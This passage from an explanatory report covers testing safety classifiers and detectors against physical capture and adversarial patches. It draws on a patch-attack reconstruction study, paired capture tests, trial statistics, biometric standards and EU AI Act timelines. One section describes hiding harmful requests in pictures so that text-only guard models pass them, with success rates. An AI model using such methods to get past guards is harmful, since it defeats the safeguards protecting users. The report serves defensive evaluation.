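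The researchers first photograph the scene without a patch from many positions. Software uses 3D Gaussian splatting to turn the photographs into a 3D model made of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. The researchers then take a patch designed for a single view, attach it to an object in the model, and produce pictures from new camera positions.

Attaching the patch is the difficult step, because a single view doesn't determine its position in three dimensions. A pattern floating in front of a sign could look right from the original viewpoint and wrong from everywhere else. The software therefore keeps the patch close to the object's surface and penalises changes to the rest of the scene.

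To find out whether the pictures predicted real results, the researchers set up seven scenes, each built around a single object. Three of the objects were road signs, and the other four were everyday items such as a laptop and a binder. They printed the patches, attached them to the real objects and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph they estimated the camera's position and produced a matching picture from the model. They also made a third version by bending the flat patch to suit the viewpoint and pasting it onto a picture of the clean scene, as a digital test would. A vision transformer then classified all three versions. The table gives the attack's success rate in each:

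| Distance | Viewing angle | Real patch | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 metre | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 metre | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 metres | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
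| Over 3 metres | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 metres | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The paper measures agreement as 100% minus the gap between the predicted and real success rates. Overall agreement is 99.30% for the reconstructed scene and 93.54% for the pasted patch. Despite its high overall agreement, the pasted patch was badly wrong in some conditions. At close range and a steep angle, its predicted success rate was 59.85%, but the real patch almost never worked. The researchers explain that a pasted patch can keep the look it has from the front, while a patch fixed to a real surface loses that look when the camera moves to the side.

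These errors don't show in the overall figures because overestimates in some conditions cancel underestimates in others. With the eight distance and angle ranges weighted equally, the pasted patch was wrong by an average of 19.0 percentage points and the reconstruction by 6.3. Even two tests with the same success rate, such as 45%, could disagree about most of the individual photographs.

Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated the attack's success by 15 to 17 points, and the pasted patch was closer to the real result. The researchers suggest that small errors in the model matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, and they focused on shorter distances in their later experiments. *AdvScene* is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction would be more accurate than a simpler test for security cameras, which often film people from more than 3 metres away.

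The researchers then tested digital patches in 87 reconstructed scenes, with 2,457 views of each. The attacks usually succeeded most often near the view the patch was designed for. In driving scenes the range of successful views was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. For attacks meant to cause any error, or to hide an object, the researchers subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch, so that a sign too far away to recognise didn't count as a successful attack.

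The method assumes a mostly static scene, and the experiments didn't vary weather, shadows or motion blur. An operator could reconstruct an empty corridor to choose camera positions for physically testing a poster on the wall. A person walking through the corridor in a patterned shirt would be much harder to reconstruct, since the fabric folds and the body turns.

### Scoring the same items before and after capture

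For a safety classifier, the most direct test of degradation is to score the same items as files and again after capture. Suppose an operator has 200 violent pictures and 800 harmless ones. The operator runs the files through a filter, photographs all 1,000 pictures on a screen, and runs the photographs through the same filter at the same threshold. These counts are invented:

| Pictures | Flagged both times | Flagged only as a file | Flagged only as a photograph | Passed both times |
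|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 violent | 168 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| 800 harmless | 30 | 10 | 34 | 726 |

The filter missed 10 violent files (5%) and 28 photographs of violent files (14%). It wrongly flagged 40 harmless files (5%) and 64 photographs of harmless files (8%), so capture made both kinds of error more common.

Both halves of the test use the same pictures, so a difference in results can't come from one half having pictures that were harder to judge to begin with. The evidence comes from the pictures whose results changed. Of the 26 violent pictures whose results changed, 22 went from flagged to missed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 1,900 tests. The operator can also look at those 22 pictures to see what they have in common.

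The threshold has to stay at its deployed value. The equal error rate (EER) on the photographs assumes a new threshold. In this example it would be between 8% and 14%, which would understate the operator's current miss rate. The EER is still useful as a second figure because it indicates how much resetting the threshold could help.

Separating the results by condition can point to a remedy. Suppose the operator photographed half of the violent pictures in a bright room and half in a dim one:

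| Room | Missed as files | Missed as photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Dim | 5 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

All the extra misses come from the dim room. An operator who knew only the 14% average might replace the filter, even though asking users to retake dark photographs could solve most of the problem.

Harmless pictures matter as much as harmful ones in the test, because a filter that flagged every photograph would miss no harmful ones. A test of an adversarial pattern also needs an ordinary pattern of the same size as a control, since any unfamiliar object can change a model's output.

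A test that finds no successful attacks should include a check that the attacks can work. Before testing commercial cars, Wang and colleagues ran their copies of the three published attacks on the detectors used in the original papers. The copies succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the papers. Without this check, they could not have ruled out a copying mistake as the reason most of the attacks had no effect on the cars.

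Finally, the tester should record what the whole system did as well as what the classifier reported. The formulas for hiding and appearing attacks show how much the two can differ. For a gun detector, the record should include whether an alert went out, who received it, whether anyone cancelled it, and whether the cancellation reached everyone who had seen the alert. A drill that followed a false alert to the principal's phone might have exposed the problem at Kenwood before the police became involved.

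### What a small number of trials can show

If an attack fails in every trial, its true success rate may still be well above zero. Suppose that it has the same chance p of success each time and that the trials are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials, all without success | 95% upper limit on the true success rate |
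|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Wang and colleagues ran each combination of car and pattern three times. For any one of the 28 combinations that had no effect, three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. Either of the two combinations that worked every time could have a true rate as low as 37%, since three successes in a row would still occur about 5% of the time at that rate. The study is much stronger evidence about the cars as a group than about any one combination.

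The limits apply only to independent trials. Thirty frames from one walk down a corridor share the same lighting, clothes and pose, so they may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Ten walks of 30 frames each might justify the 26% limit but not the 1.0% one.

Testing every combination of conditions soon requires many trials. Three distances, three light levels and two angles make 18 combinations, and 30 trials of each would require 540 walks. An operator who can't run that many could use a reconstruction or a digital test to find the conditions that look worst, and concentrate the walks there. The walks should also cover a few conditions that look safe, in case the reconstruction or digital test ranked them wrongly.

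Testers can measure a gun detector's false alerts on ordinary school days, but measuring misses requires staged trials with replica guns. To show with 95% confidence that the detector raises false alerts in fewer than one in ten million decisions, testers would need about 30 million independent harmless decisions with no false alerts. Nobody could stage that many, but the hypothetical district with 7,000 cameras makes 30 million decisions in 71 minutes. Successive frames are not independent, so the real test would take far longer, perhaps weeks. During that time, alerts would go to the testers instead of the staff.

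### Which component refused

Recording only the final action can give the wrong component credit for it. A chatbot behind a guard model has two ways to refuse a harmful request: the guard can block it, or the chatbot can decline to answer. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. When the guard blocked a request, it returned a fixed message and the chatbot never received the request, so no refusal could count twice. The researchers could calculate the guard's share from responses that they had already stored:

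Guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + chatbot refusals)

They tested one text guard with two open models, using 100 harmful requests at a time:

| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Chatbot refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
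| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

No deployed guard would face the test in the last row, because the evaluator gave the guard the text that the attacker had hidden. Zhang and colleagues found that released evaluation code makes this mistake easy, though they documented only one case in which the mistake inflated a result.

A capture test could go wrong in the same way. If an evaluator plays a threat across a room but gives the text filter the written script instead of the speech recogniser's transcript, the filter will look unaffected by the room. A picture filter will also look unaffected by capture if it receives the original file because the test software stores it next to the photograph. The evaluator should save exactly what each component received.

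The guard in the first row couldn't read pictures. It passed 100 harmful requests in picture form and 200 harmless ones, so its decision didn't depend on the content. You couldn't see this from the overall refusal rate. With one chatbot, the system with this kind of text-only guard refused 91 of 100 requests, although the guard itself blocked none of them. The system with a guard that could read pictures refused all 100, and that guard blocked 99 of them.

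The difference became obvious with a chatbot that refused fewer requests. Without a guard, 60% of the requests sent as pictures produced harmful answers. The guard that could read pictures reduced this to 2%, while the rates with two text-only guards were 59% and 61%. A company that tested only the complete system might therefore not discover that its guard had been doing nothing until it replaced the chatbot.

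The study also shows why the test should include harmless requests. With Google's Gemini models, the defence with the best safety figure in one comparison refused 74% to 100% of matched harmless requests.

### Lessons from testing face and fingerprint readers

Makers of biometric systems have faced physical attacks for much longer than makers of content filters have. A presentation attack is an attempt to interfere with such a system at its sensor, for example by holding a printed photograph up to a face recognition camera. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) is an international standard for testing software that detects these attacks.

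The standard defines a separate rate for each of two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), or miss rate, is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), or false alarm rate, is the share of genuine presentations that it treats as attacks. Testers calculate the APCER separately for each "species" of attack, meaning fakes made by the same method.

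An example in the standard explains why. Two systems each face ten species of attack, with 100 attempts per species:

| System | Attacks detected overall | Detected in nine species | Detected in the tenth species |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| System 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past it every time. If something else prevents attackers from using that species, System 1 is the better choice. The standard also defines a worst-case figure, the APCER of the most successful species at a given level of attacker skill and resources. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be the miss rate for the most damaging pattern or capture condition, reported alongside the average.

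Testers also count attempts that get no response from the system. Safety classifiers can fail this way too, for instance when a speech recogniser returns an empty transcript for a noisy recording. A test that discards such recordings could hide a miss.

The standard distinguishes tests of the attack detector, the data capture subsystem and the full system. For full systems that verify identity, one measure adds the share of impostors accepted to the share of genuine users rejected, both at the same fixed threshold, so a system can't get a good result by rejecting everybody. The standard excludes the security of the overall system, so it doesn't cover much later steps such as a police response.

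ISO/IEC warns that error rates for one set of fakes may not apply to another, because attackers can invent new types without limit. It also warns that a more skilled tester may get different results with the same materials, and that even a slight change to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. A school that replaces its cameras would have similar reasons to repeat its tests.

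Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, used these measures in a NIST test of 82 algorithms from 45 developers, with pictures and videos of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. They kept the pictures on NIST computers and initially kept the attack types secret, to discourage developers from tuning their algorithms to the test.

Several algorithms detected every photograph of a printed or displayed face while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine users. At that false alarm rate, the best algorithm missed 13% of attempts to impersonate somebody using one undisclosed type of attack. For attempts to avoid recognition using the same type of attack, the best algorithm missed 62%.

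All the algorithms made more errors on printed and displayed faces when the picture was zoomed in enough to hide the person's hands and the edge of the paper or tablet. Some algorithms had presumably been relying on those clues. Researchers who test a content filter on photographs of screens should therefore include both loose shots, which show the screen's frame, and tight crops.

For its two main measures, NIST sets the threshold to produce a chosen error rate instead of using a deployed value. In one, 1% of genuine users trigger a false alarm, and in the other, the algorithm misses 1% of attacks. The second measure requires a different threshold for each type of attack, but a product that checks customers' faces usually needs a single threshold, set before the type of attack is known. The test also used stored pictures, so it left out live capture and the user's interaction with the camera.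 Ngan and colleagues accepted this so they could give every algorithm the same large test.

### What standards and law ask for

Safety classifiers have no widely used equivalent of the biometric standard. Vassilev and colleagues describe NIST's taxonomy of attacks as a common language meant to inform later standards and practice guides. The taxonomy helps testers describe attacks consistently, but it isn't a test protocol or a standard that a product can pass.

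The European Union's AI Act goes further for the systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults that arise in their operating environment. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against adversarial examples, which the article names explicitly.

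The article therefore covers both ordinary degradation and deliberate attack. But it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't say whether providers must measure accuracy before or after capture. A provider could perhaps satisfy the wording by measuring accuracy on digital files, unless later technical standards or regulators require more.

Most of these obligations are not yet in force. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that an amending regulation has postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The remaining high-risk rules follow in August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated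 October 2026).

Even then, Article 15 may not apply to many of the classifiers discussed here. Annex III, as adopted, covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement, but it doesn't list content filters or weapon detectors as such. Whether a product is covered depends on its purpose. The Act doesn't protect a school district in Maryland in any case, so if the district wants paired tests at a fixed threshold, it will have to ask for them in its vendor contract.
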